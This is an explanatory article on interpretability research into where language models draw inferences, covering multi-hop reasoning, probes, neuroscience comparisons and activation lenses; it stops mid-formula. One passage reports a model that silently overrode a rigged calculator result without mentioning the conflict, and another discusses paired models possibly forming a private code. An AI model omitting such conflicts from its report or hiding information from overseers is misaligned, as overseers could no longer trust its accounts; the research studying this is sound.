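# Locating Where Neural Networks Draw Inferences

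## What counts as an inference inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Training, not a programmer, determines those steps. It adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right. A trained network often answers questions whose answers appear nowhere in the input, so it has to work them out somewhere between input and output. Researchers in interpretability, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to find where. They record the network's internal activity while it processes a question and look for the place where a conclusion appears. Most of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, and nearly all of those use a design called the transformer.

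In the standard example, from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), a model has to complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The correct completion is Lula. A person would recall that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and then recall who his mother was. His name is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if a model takes the same route, its internal numbers must represent him at some point.

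### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is called its token position. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage the vector holds little more than the token's identity.

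The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that most later work relies on. Each layer has two halves. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, each copying information from the vector at one position and adding it to the vector at another. Information moves only forwards through the text, so the position of "is" can receive information from the position of "Superstition", but not the other way round. The second half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It runs the vector through simple units called neurons and adds the result back to the vector. People often speak of "attention layers" and "MLP layers", but they usually count each pair as one layer, and by that count GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96.

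Both halves add to the vector rather than replacing it. The vector at each position is a running total, called the residual stream, of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added so far. The residual stream only carries information between layers. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding multiplies the vector at the final position to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to pick the next token. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model repeatedly adds the new token to the text and runs another forward pass.

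An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position while processing an input. A twelve-token prompt in a 96-layer model has 1,152 such locations in the residual stream alone. Asking where the model made an inference can therefore mean asking at which layer or at which token position, and usually means both. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in models with 32 to 80 layers, following the positions of "Imagine" and "is" through every layer. John Lennon tended to become readable at "Imagine" in early layers, and Yoko Ono at "is" in later layers.

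### A working definition

To locate inferences in a neural network, we define an inference as the computation of information that is not in the input but that the answer depends on.

"Not in the input" means that the input does not state the information, even though the input and the weights together determine everything a network computes. Getting from "Superstition" to Stevie Wonder is an inference, while copying the word "Superstition" from one position to another is not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, gives a small example. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, and applied a lens, a method that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The words included "halfway" and "done", which meet the first condition because they occur in neither the prompt nor the reply.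 A word list cannot show whether the counting depended on them.

Requiring dependence also rules out shortcuts. Suppose a model's training text often mentioned "Superstition" and Lula close together. The song title might then call up her name directly, without using the model's representation of Stevie Wonder, even if a tool could find that representation. Biran and colleagues tried to screen for such shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. If a model still produced Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is", which doesn't mention the performer, they excluded the case.

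Yang and colleagues tested the two steps separately. They call each step a hop, and the unstated answer in the middle, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. For the first hop, they compared prompts such as "the singer of 'Thriller'" and "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether the second raised the internal score for Stevie Wonder's name. For the second hop, they artificially raised that score and checked whether the model's completion moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Over 45,595 prompts and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, the first effect appeared about 70% of the time and the second about 60%. Both appeared together in roughly 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. On average that is weak evidence, but the results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared together in more than 80% of prompts.

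Under this definition, an inference can reach a wrong conclusion. A model that mistakenly identifies Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition", and therefore names Katherine as the singer's mother, has still drawn an inference.

A leap is an inference whose conclusion appears abruptly, with no written steps leading up to it. The word covers two different events. The first happens inside a single forward pass, as when the model answers "Lula" without writing the intermediate step, Stevie Wonder. The answer looks abrupt from outside, but it may build up gradually over many layers within the pass. The second happens while a model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before their final answer. Halfway through a page of working, the answer the model favours may switch from 12 to 15, though no sentence on the page explains the change. Researchers look for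 this kind of leap along the text, over hundreds or thousands of passes. Related work looks for the commitment boundary, the step after which the final answer is essentially fixed. Evidence for a leap inside a pass is not evidence for a leap in the text, but the two can be connected. Every written token is produced by a forward pass, so an unexplained switch in the text may come from an unstated step inside a pass.

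### How many steps fit into one pass

A layer can only use what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The lookup of Stevie Wonder's mother cannot start until something in the residual stream represents Stevie Wonder, so it has to happen in a later layer than the lookup of the singer. Independent steps can share a layer, but a step that depends on another needs a later one, so the fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can do in sequence in one forward pass.

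Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, watched this queue form. They trained small models of the GPT-2 type on invented people and then asked questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with up to four hops. To see which layers mattered for which hop they used patching, which replaces an activation in one run with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Disturbing the first bridge entity did most damage in the first layer, disturbing the second did most in layers two and three, and the later ones followed in order. The paper also proves a lower bound. A transformer that answers every *k*-hop question of this kind must have a number of layers *L* satisfying

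*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

where *p* is the numerical precision in bits, *d* the width of the vectors and *H* the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the heads look does not depend on which person the question starts from, and it covers the worst set of relations, not every set.

The bound is much weaker than it looks. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem requires a second layer only for questions of more than a million hops. It shows that the number of layers needed must eventually grow in proportion to *k*, but it doesn't explain why four hops should occupy most of a small network. The patching results are better evidence for that. Depth was also not the only obstacle, since on the larger dataset, learning to answer four-hop questions took a hundred times as many training questions as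 learning to answer two-hop ones.

A model can get around the limit by writing out an intermediate result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer, a result from the late layers can get back to the early ones only through the written token. If the model writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the next pass starts with the name in its input and can use every layer for the one remaining hop. The paper's measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through something readable, counted in elementary operations. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper calculates upper bounds between 4,490 and 11,662. This depth rises in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the width and of the text length, because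 a network can sum a long list of numbers in a few rounds by adding pairs in parallel. Making a model wider therefore adds mostly parallel computation.

Test scores are consistent with this. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested three open models of 28, 32 and 64 layers with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised the 28-layer model's score on school mathematics problems from 23% to 91%. Across all three models, it added between 54 and 68 percentage points on two mathematics tests, but at most 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests that rely mainly on recall. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps in a problem rose, but it stayed roughly level when the models wrote out their steps. The "no reasoning" condition allowed a few dozen tokens of output, so it was not limited to a single pass. Some of the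 high recall scores may also come from test questions that leaked into the training data.

Newer models fit more into a pass than LLaMA-2 did. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, posed questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, against 9.7% and 3.9% for the older GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four hops. (Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to suppress it by a workaround, and the Gemini figures are less secure than the rest.)

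Another of Greenblatt's tests is evidence against the idea that these models run out of layers after three hops. When the prompt laid out the relevant facts in tables and repeated the problem several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. Retrieving facts from the weights, in addition to chaining them, therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question also raised Gemini's accuracy on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%, although this padding adds positions and no layers.

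All of this assumes that a pass goes through the stack of layers once. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops, and some experimental designs feed vectors back to the start in place of words. Locating an activation in such a model requires a third coordinate, the loop number. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such a technique, called recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth has grown only slowly in recent years among models with published designs. So there is still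 a limit on unwritten steps, though nobody outside the companies knows exactly where it lies for the leading closed models.

### Decodable and used

The second part of the definition, that the answer depends on the information, is harder to establish. Information is decodable if some tool can read it out of an activation, whether or not the model uses it. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from activations. The model uses information if an intervention, such as erasing or replacing that information, changes its answer.

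Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, separated decodability from causal use in a setting where they knew the right method in advance. They trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets, as in ([{}]). They could decode three quantities: how deeply nested the current position is, how far apart two brackets stand in the nesting structure, and which open bracket must be closed next. Erasing the directions that encode depth or distance from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking the one attention link to the bracket that must be closed next cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point. However, further interventions on the vectors that steer attention suggested that depth and distance help to direct that link. A quantity that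 seems unused may therefore be unused only at the place where someone intervened. The evidence also comes from networks with just two layers and one head per layer.

A network can also use information that a probe recovers poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens, to count objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the total poorly from an object's patch, yet moving that patch's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the network's count from one to two. In the final layers, the probe read the total from the same kind of patch with over 90% accuracy, but moving the patch's activation had no effect. Anyone relying on the probe alone would have placed the counting in the wrong layers.

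Activations are hard to read partly because large language models rarely have one neuron per concept, such as a neuron for Stevie Wonder and another for mothers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can hold more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it kept more of them, at narrower angles, even though they then overlapped.

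The drawback is interference. Suppose five concepts are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If one concept is present, each of its neighbours registers at 0.31 although it is absent, and a simple threshold removes the error. But if two concepts are present with an absent one between them, the absent one registers at 0.62 and the two present ones at only 0.19 each. A tool that reads off the strongest direction would then report the absent concept. Collisions this bad should be rare in a large model, though the toy networks can't show how rare. Vectors with thousands of dimensions have room for vastly more directions at nearly right angles, and most concepts are absent at any given moment.

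## From brain sensors to activation scans

Neuroscientists tried to detect when people draw inferences well before anyone tried this in language models. They mainly used electroencephalography (EEG) and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). EEG uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. It follows changes over milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where in the brain they come from. fMRI locates activity more precisely but tracks it more slowly. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in nearby neurons, and Eickenberg, Varoquaux and colleagues put its resolution at millimetres and seconds.

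### Insight in the scanner

Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight*, used both instruments on the same word puzzles. Participants saw three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and had 30 seconds to think of a fourth that makes a familiar word or phrase with each of them (here "apple"). They pressed a button when they had a solution, said it aloud, and then reported whether it had come with a feeling of insight. The experimenters had told them beforehand that insight meant the answer came to mind all at once and seemed obviously right. Participants solved some puzzles with insight and others without it, so the researchers could compare the two on the same kind of puzzle.

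Thirteen people gave usable fMRI data on 124 puzzles. They solved 59% and reported insight for 56% of their solutions. The right anterior superior temporal gyrus, a ridge towards the front of the right temporal lobe, responded more strongly when a solution came with insight. Earlier studies had linked this area with connecting distantly related meanings. The difference was small, peaking at about 0.3% of the signal, but 12 of the 13 participants showed it. The matching area on the left showed no such difference. Solutions with insight took about as long as the others (10.3 seconds against 11.3), so harder puzzles probably don't explain the extra activity.

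The EEG experiment, on 19 new people, measured the timing of this activity. When a solution came with insight, a burst of gamma activity, at about 39 cycles per second, appeared over the right temporal lobe about 0.3 seconds before the button press. In the second or so before that burst, gamma activity was the same for both kinds of solution. With insight, though, slower alpha waves, at about 10 cycles per second, strengthened over the back of the right hemisphere from about 1.4 to 0.4 seconds before the press. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that the brain was reducing its visual input to protect a faint idea from interference. In an NSF interview, *What happens when 'Aha!' strikes*, John Kounios, one of the researchers, compared this to people looking away when asked a hard question.

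Jung-Beeman and colleagues interpreted the gamma burst as the moment when a solution becomes conscious. Earlier experiments had shown that people who have not yet solved a puzzle read its solution word faster than an unrelated word, so the brain seems to be working on the answer already. If so, the inference happened before the burst, and the sensors did not detect it. Neural networks present a similar problem, because the layer where a conclusion becomes readable may come after the layers that computed it.

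Later studies have not settled on one brain signature. Sandkühler and Bhattacharya (2008), in *Deconstructing Insight*, used EEG and similar puzzles to separate the stages of insight, from getting stuck to the feeling of suddenness. A 2024 review, *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, places their gamma effects over the back of the head and notes that such studies sort solutions by what people report. Nobody yet knows whether the findings would hold with a behavioural criterion, such as an abrupt jump in performance.

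Evidence from stimulating the brain is mixed too. A 2017 experiment, *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, found no significant effect on verbal insight. *Illumination Onset*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, cites work in which gamma-frequency stimulation over the right temporal cortex increased the number of insight solutions.

Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, looked for a change in what the brain represents rather than a burst of activity. They showed 31 people 120 Mooney images, stark black-and-white pictures in which an ordinary object, such as a dog or a snail, is hard to make out. After identifying an object, participants rated how sudden, certain and pleasant the solution felt, and the researchers added the three ratings into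 one insight score. They then compared the pattern of fMRI activity in six visual regions half a second after the picture appeared with the pattern at the button press. The pattern should change when a participant recognizes the object, and change more when the insight is stronger.

It did so in two of the six regions. The effects were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02, and there was no reliable effect across all six regions together. A pattern can also change for reasons unrelated to the object, so Becker and colleagues checked whether it came to reflect what the object was. They used two artificial networks, the image classifier AlexNet and the word model Word2Vec, to measure how similar any two of the 120 objects are, then tested whether the brain patterns showed the same similarities. In both regions the match improved between the first pattern and the second, and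 more so when the insight was stronger. Five days later, the odds of remembering an object were about twice as high if the participant had identified it with strong insight.

Strong insight also accompanied 40.5% of wrong identifications, compared with 65.3% of correct ones. The brain analyses covered only correct answers, so they cannot show whether brain activity differs between false and correct insights.

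### Maps, directions and a "brain scan"

The idea of scanning a neural network in a similar way is about a decade old. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks, which learn to play Atari games from screen pixels by estimating the future score of each possible move. They let a trained network play and recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer in each of 120,000 game states. They then used the t-SNE algorithm to draw a map that places states with similar activations close together, and coloured it by facts about the game, such as the position of the ball.

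In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side and bounce the ball around above the wall. The map showed the network following this plan. The states in which it was digging formed their own clusters, and play stayed inside those clusters until the tunnel was finished. All the paths from there to the next group of clusters ran through a single point on the map. This point is a turning point of a kind, though it marks a change in the game as much as in the network. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the map separated states in which the submarine had picked up a diver from those in which it hadn't. But having a diver did not raise the network's estimate of its future score, and the network sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

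The team compared the technique to "an fMRI for computers", according to a *New Scientist* article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. In the same article, Nir Ben Zrihem, one of the researchers, warned that nobody can say all of a network's intelligence is in one area. The maps covered one layer, and people had to interpret the clusters by eye.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) took the comparison with neuroscience further. Some neuroscientists explain thought by tracing connections between individual neurons, and others by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. The paper takes the second approach and introduces a scanning method based on it, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT).

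A LAT scan begins with prompts designed to bring out one concept. A typical prompt asks the model to consider the amount of honesty in a passage and breaks off at "The amount of honesty is". To capture something a model does, such as lying, the researchers pair a prompt that calls for the behaviour with one that doesn't. They then record the activations, usually at the last token. The final step, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets out, subtracts one activation from another and looks for a direction that the differences have in common. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If *v* is this direction, called the reading vector, and *h* is a new activation, then

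score = *v* · *h* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ

measures how strongly the concept registers in *h*.

Zou and colleagues also pushed activations along such directions to make a model more honest, which raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. LAT is still in use. *L2V-CoT* (2025) uses it to transfer chain-of-thought reasoning from language models to models that also handle images. To locate inferences with LAT, though, someone has to choose the concept before the scan. In the "Superstition" example, a scan for honesty would not find Stevie Wonder, and a researcher would have to guess the intermediate step before scanning for him.

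In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a much larger goal, which was to give leading models a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to treat the problems, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI to follow a disease. Amodei bet that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

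As of December 2026, that target date is close. The lens that Anthropic's researchers applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5 this year is far narrower in scope than the check-up Amodei described, because it only lists words for a person to interpret.

### The functional localizer

Most of these proposals borrow the idea of a brain scan but little of the procedure. The functional localizer is an exception. Neuroscientists use it to define the brain's language areas by what they respond to rather than by their anatomy. Each participant reads sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the researchers mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to language models, using the same kind of materials.

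They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. They treated each number in those outputs as a unit. For each unit they calculated a *t*-value, which compares the gap between the two conditions with the amount of noise:

*t* = (*m*ₛ − *m*ₙ) / √(*s*ₛ²/240 + *s*ₙ²/240)

Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₙ are the unit's average activation on sentences and non-words, and *s*ₛ and *s*ₙ are the standard deviations. If a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions, its *t*-value is about 6.6. A noisier unit with the same averages but standard deviations of 2 has a *t*-value of only 1.6.

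The researchers ranked all units by this value and took the top 1% as the model's language network. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, so this selects about 1,311 of its 131,072 units. The cut-off would select that many units even if the model had no language network. The evidence for one comes from the next step, in which the researchers ablated (disabled) the selected units and measured what the model lost. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen units.

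Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when its language units were ablated, but still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were ablated. Across ten models and three sets of language tests, ablating the language units, just 0.125% of the total, lowered scores by a large margin (an effect size of 0.8), while ablating random units had little effect (0.1). The language units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to ordinary language, as the brain's language areas do. Ablating them hurt performance far more on judging whether a sentence is grammatical than on judging whether a passage answers a question, so some language tasks seem to rely on other units as well.

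Finding a model's language network is still far from finding where it draws inferences. AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiments with localizers for reasoning and social understanding are more relevant here, but their results were much less consistent across models than those for language. Ablation showed specialised units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social understanding in four.

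Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and five models that also take images. They looked for mathematical reasoning units by contrasting hard sums with easy ones, and for social reasoning units by contrasting ten stories about a person's outdated belief with ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story require the model to keep track of a scene that no longer exists, but only the belief stories involve a mind. The researchers then ablated the 1% of units that the localizer ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from ablating random units or the 1% with the lowest activation.

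Ablating the top units did no more harm than either control. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, ablating the *least* active units did the most harm. The localizers also failed to separate the two abilities. Ablating the units selected for arithmetic hurt social reasoning more than ablating those selected for social reasoning did.

This does not show that models lack specialised machinery for reasoning. Ten stories per condition is little data for ranking over a hundred thousand units, and the arithmetic consisted only of addition and subtraction, as Jamaa and colleagues acknowledge. They also looked only at each layer's output, not at the attention heads and neurons inside it. Superposition may be part of the problem too, since it makes single units a poor place to look for a concept. A direction of the kind LAT looks for would be a better target. Still, the result undermines the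 natural assumption that the units that become more active during reasoning are the ones that contribute to it.

### What a network allows that a brain does not

A network is in several respects a far better subject for this work than a person. The fMRI images in the word-puzzle study divided the brain into blocks of about 3.75 by 3.75 by 5 millimetres, each containing an enormous number of neurons, and the scanner took two seconds to capture each image. In a network, researchers can record every activation at every layer and token position directly and without delay, rather than inferring activity from blood flow. Amodei used this point to try to recruit neuroscientists.

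Experiments are also easier to repeat on a network than on a person. Someone who has found "apple" can't solve "pine, crab, sauce" for the first time again, so the 2004 study had to compare different puzzles solved in different ways. Researchers can run a network a thousand times on the same input from the same starting point, or change only one word. They can also intervene far more precisely than brain stimulation allows. A current through the scalp affects a whole region, whereas researchers can ablate one unit at one position and restore it a moment later.

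The comparison is weaker in two other ways. In the brain studies, each solution had a label because participants reported whether it came with insight. A model can produce the words "aha" or "wait", but it is hard to tell whether they mean anything comparable. The 0.3 seconds between the gamma burst and the button press also has no direct counterpart inside a forward pass, where events are ordered by layer. A model has something like a time course only in written reasoning, which stretches over many passes.

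The measurements are better, but recording everything makes the statistical problem worse, because it gives a researcher more places to find a pattern by accident.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses in small regions of the fish because it did not correct for multiple comparisons. A test with a 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for one measurement, but on the 131,072 units of LLaMA-3-8B it would give about 6,550 false alarms.

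*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from methods for explaining neural networks. The equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so there should be nothing to explain. Yet saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove the output, can look just as plausible after the weights are scrambled. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into components that are rarely active, extract apparently meaningful components from random transformers. Even some intervention-based methods can fit an explanation to a random network.

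The paper gives a small demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as it would have for the fish. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, which is harder to dismiss. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to go with bad reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it came from the input words and the network did not infer it.

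The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network's score is *T*, and *k* of the *B* randomised copies score at least as high, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

is the probability of a result this good if training had contributed nothing. With 100 copies of which three match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, provided none of them matches. Some versions of the test cost very little, since it is possible to randomise a single layer or rotate the activations at random without training anything new.

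Comparing trained models with randomised copies considerably weakens some familiar findings. With probes for sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically better than the randomised copies. In the third experiment, the researchers probed the small model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the first layer explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after they passed through a stack of random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word vectors, and by the end of the network their advantage over the random layers was statistically clear. So the model seems to compute something about geography,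 but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

This test matters for locating inferences because an inference has to produce information that is not in the input. A probe's raw accuracy reflects both what the network computed and information already in the words, and comparison with a randomised copy of the network helps to separate the two. Ablation is partly protected against false positives like the dead salmon, because an untrained network writes gibberish and has no language ability to lose. The damage that AlKhamissi and colleagues measured therefore could not have come from an untrained network.

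Ablation has a different weakness, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a toy system. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy an input *X* that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Ablating *A* by setting it to 0 leaves the output correct because *B* still copies *X*. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that *A* does nothing, but if they had instead removed *B* and seen that *A* could manage alone, they might conclude that *A* does everything. Randomised copies don't help, because both pathways are real.

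A more specific intervention separates the possibilities. Setting *A* to 1 when the input is 0 wrongly makes the output 1, and so does setting *B* to 1, so both parts influence the answer. Real language models have backup pathways of this kind, and the null results of Jamaa and colleagues could partly reflect them. The right intervention is obvious in the toy system, but in a large network nobody knows beforehand which parts can replace which, and the backups may change from one input to the next.

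## Reading intermediate conclusions from activations

Researchers have to find an intermediate conclusion before they can ablate or replace it. Probes and LAT scans require them to guess the conclusion first. Other tools convert an activation into words without such a guess, and those words may name a conclusion that nobody expected. Because these tools use different methods to produce the words, they are prone to different kinds of errors.

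### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest of these tools is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At the end of a forward pass, a model rescales the final vector to a standard size and applies the unembedding matrix to get its token scores, called logits. The logit lens performs this last step early, on the vector from an intermediate layer. If *h* is that vector and *W* is the unembedding matrix, then

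scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

where norm is the rescaling. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and people usually read only the top ten or so. The lens needs no training and costs one matrix multiplication.

The logit lens assumes that a direction that represents "Mars" halfway through the network still represents it at the end. This is roughly true in late layers, where few layers remain to change the vector, but much less so in early ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that include one whose answer is the colour of Mars. In the upper layers, the logit lens listed "Mars" and then "red". In lower layers, it listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

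The tuned lens, from 2023, is designed to correct for the change of directions between layers. For each layer, it uses a matrix and a constant vector to translate activations into the final layer's format. The translation is trained to make the lens's ranking match the model's eventual prediction as closely as possible. At every depth, the tuned lens predicts Sonnet 4.5's next token better than the other lenses do.

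This target is wrong for locating inferences because it trains the lens to predict the final answer as early as possible, whether or not the model has worked it out yet. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only sometimes, further down the list. A researcher relying on this lens would conclude that the model had found the colour without identifying the planet. In roughly the first third of the network, the fitted matrix left activations almost unchanged, and the constant vector accounted for nearly all of the lens's advantage. Because that vector is the same for every input, it carries no information about how the model is processing a particular question.

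### Using a language model as the reader

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to translate an activation into text. A researcher takes an activation from a run on the question of interest and starts a second run on an unrelated prompt that sets up a pattern of repetition, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →". The researcher replaces the activation at "x" with the one from the first run and lets the model continue. If the activation represents John Lennon, the model should write his name. Biran and colleagues used this method to find Lennon at the position of "Imagine". The output can be several tokens long, which is useful for names.

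However, the layers in the second run can also draw inferences. If an activation represents only the song, these layers might infer "John Lennon" from it, which would make the inference seem to have happened earlier than it did.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models specifically for this job. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

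FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average activation, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The FVE is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

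This objective doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

A verbaliser can help locate where a model draws an inference. In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had later drawn on that result. The researchers then traced which internal components contributed to the answer and found that components for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model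 was reading the problem.

The verbaliser also produces false claims. Given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its statements about general themes were more reliable than its specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the input text, because there is no comparable record of the model's reasoning to check against.

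The verbaliser is also a capable language model, and the researchers acknowledge that it might draw its own inferences. If an activation represented only an animal that spins webs, the verbaliser might write "spider" before the model under study had inferred this. Patchscopes has the same problem, but it is worse here because the verbaliser has much more opportunity to reason.

The compute required is another obstacle to following a conclusion through the layers. Each autoencoder covers only one layer, and training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation. Reading the whole residual stream for a twelve-token prompt in a 96-layer model would take 96 autoencoders and more than half a million tokens of text.

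### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which keeps the low-compute design of the logit lens but translates between layers differently. It measures what an activation causes the model to output.

Suppose someone changes one number in the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* by a tiny amount. The final layer's activations then change slightly too, at position *t* and at later positions. Dividing those changes by the size of the nudge gives a set of derivatives, and repeating this for every number in the activation gives a table of them, called a Jacobian. The researchers computed such tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, taken from text like that used in training, and averaged them:

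*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

E stands for the average over passages, over positions *t*, and over the same and later positions *t*′. This yields one fixed matrix per layer. To read a new activation *h* from layer ℓ, the lens computes
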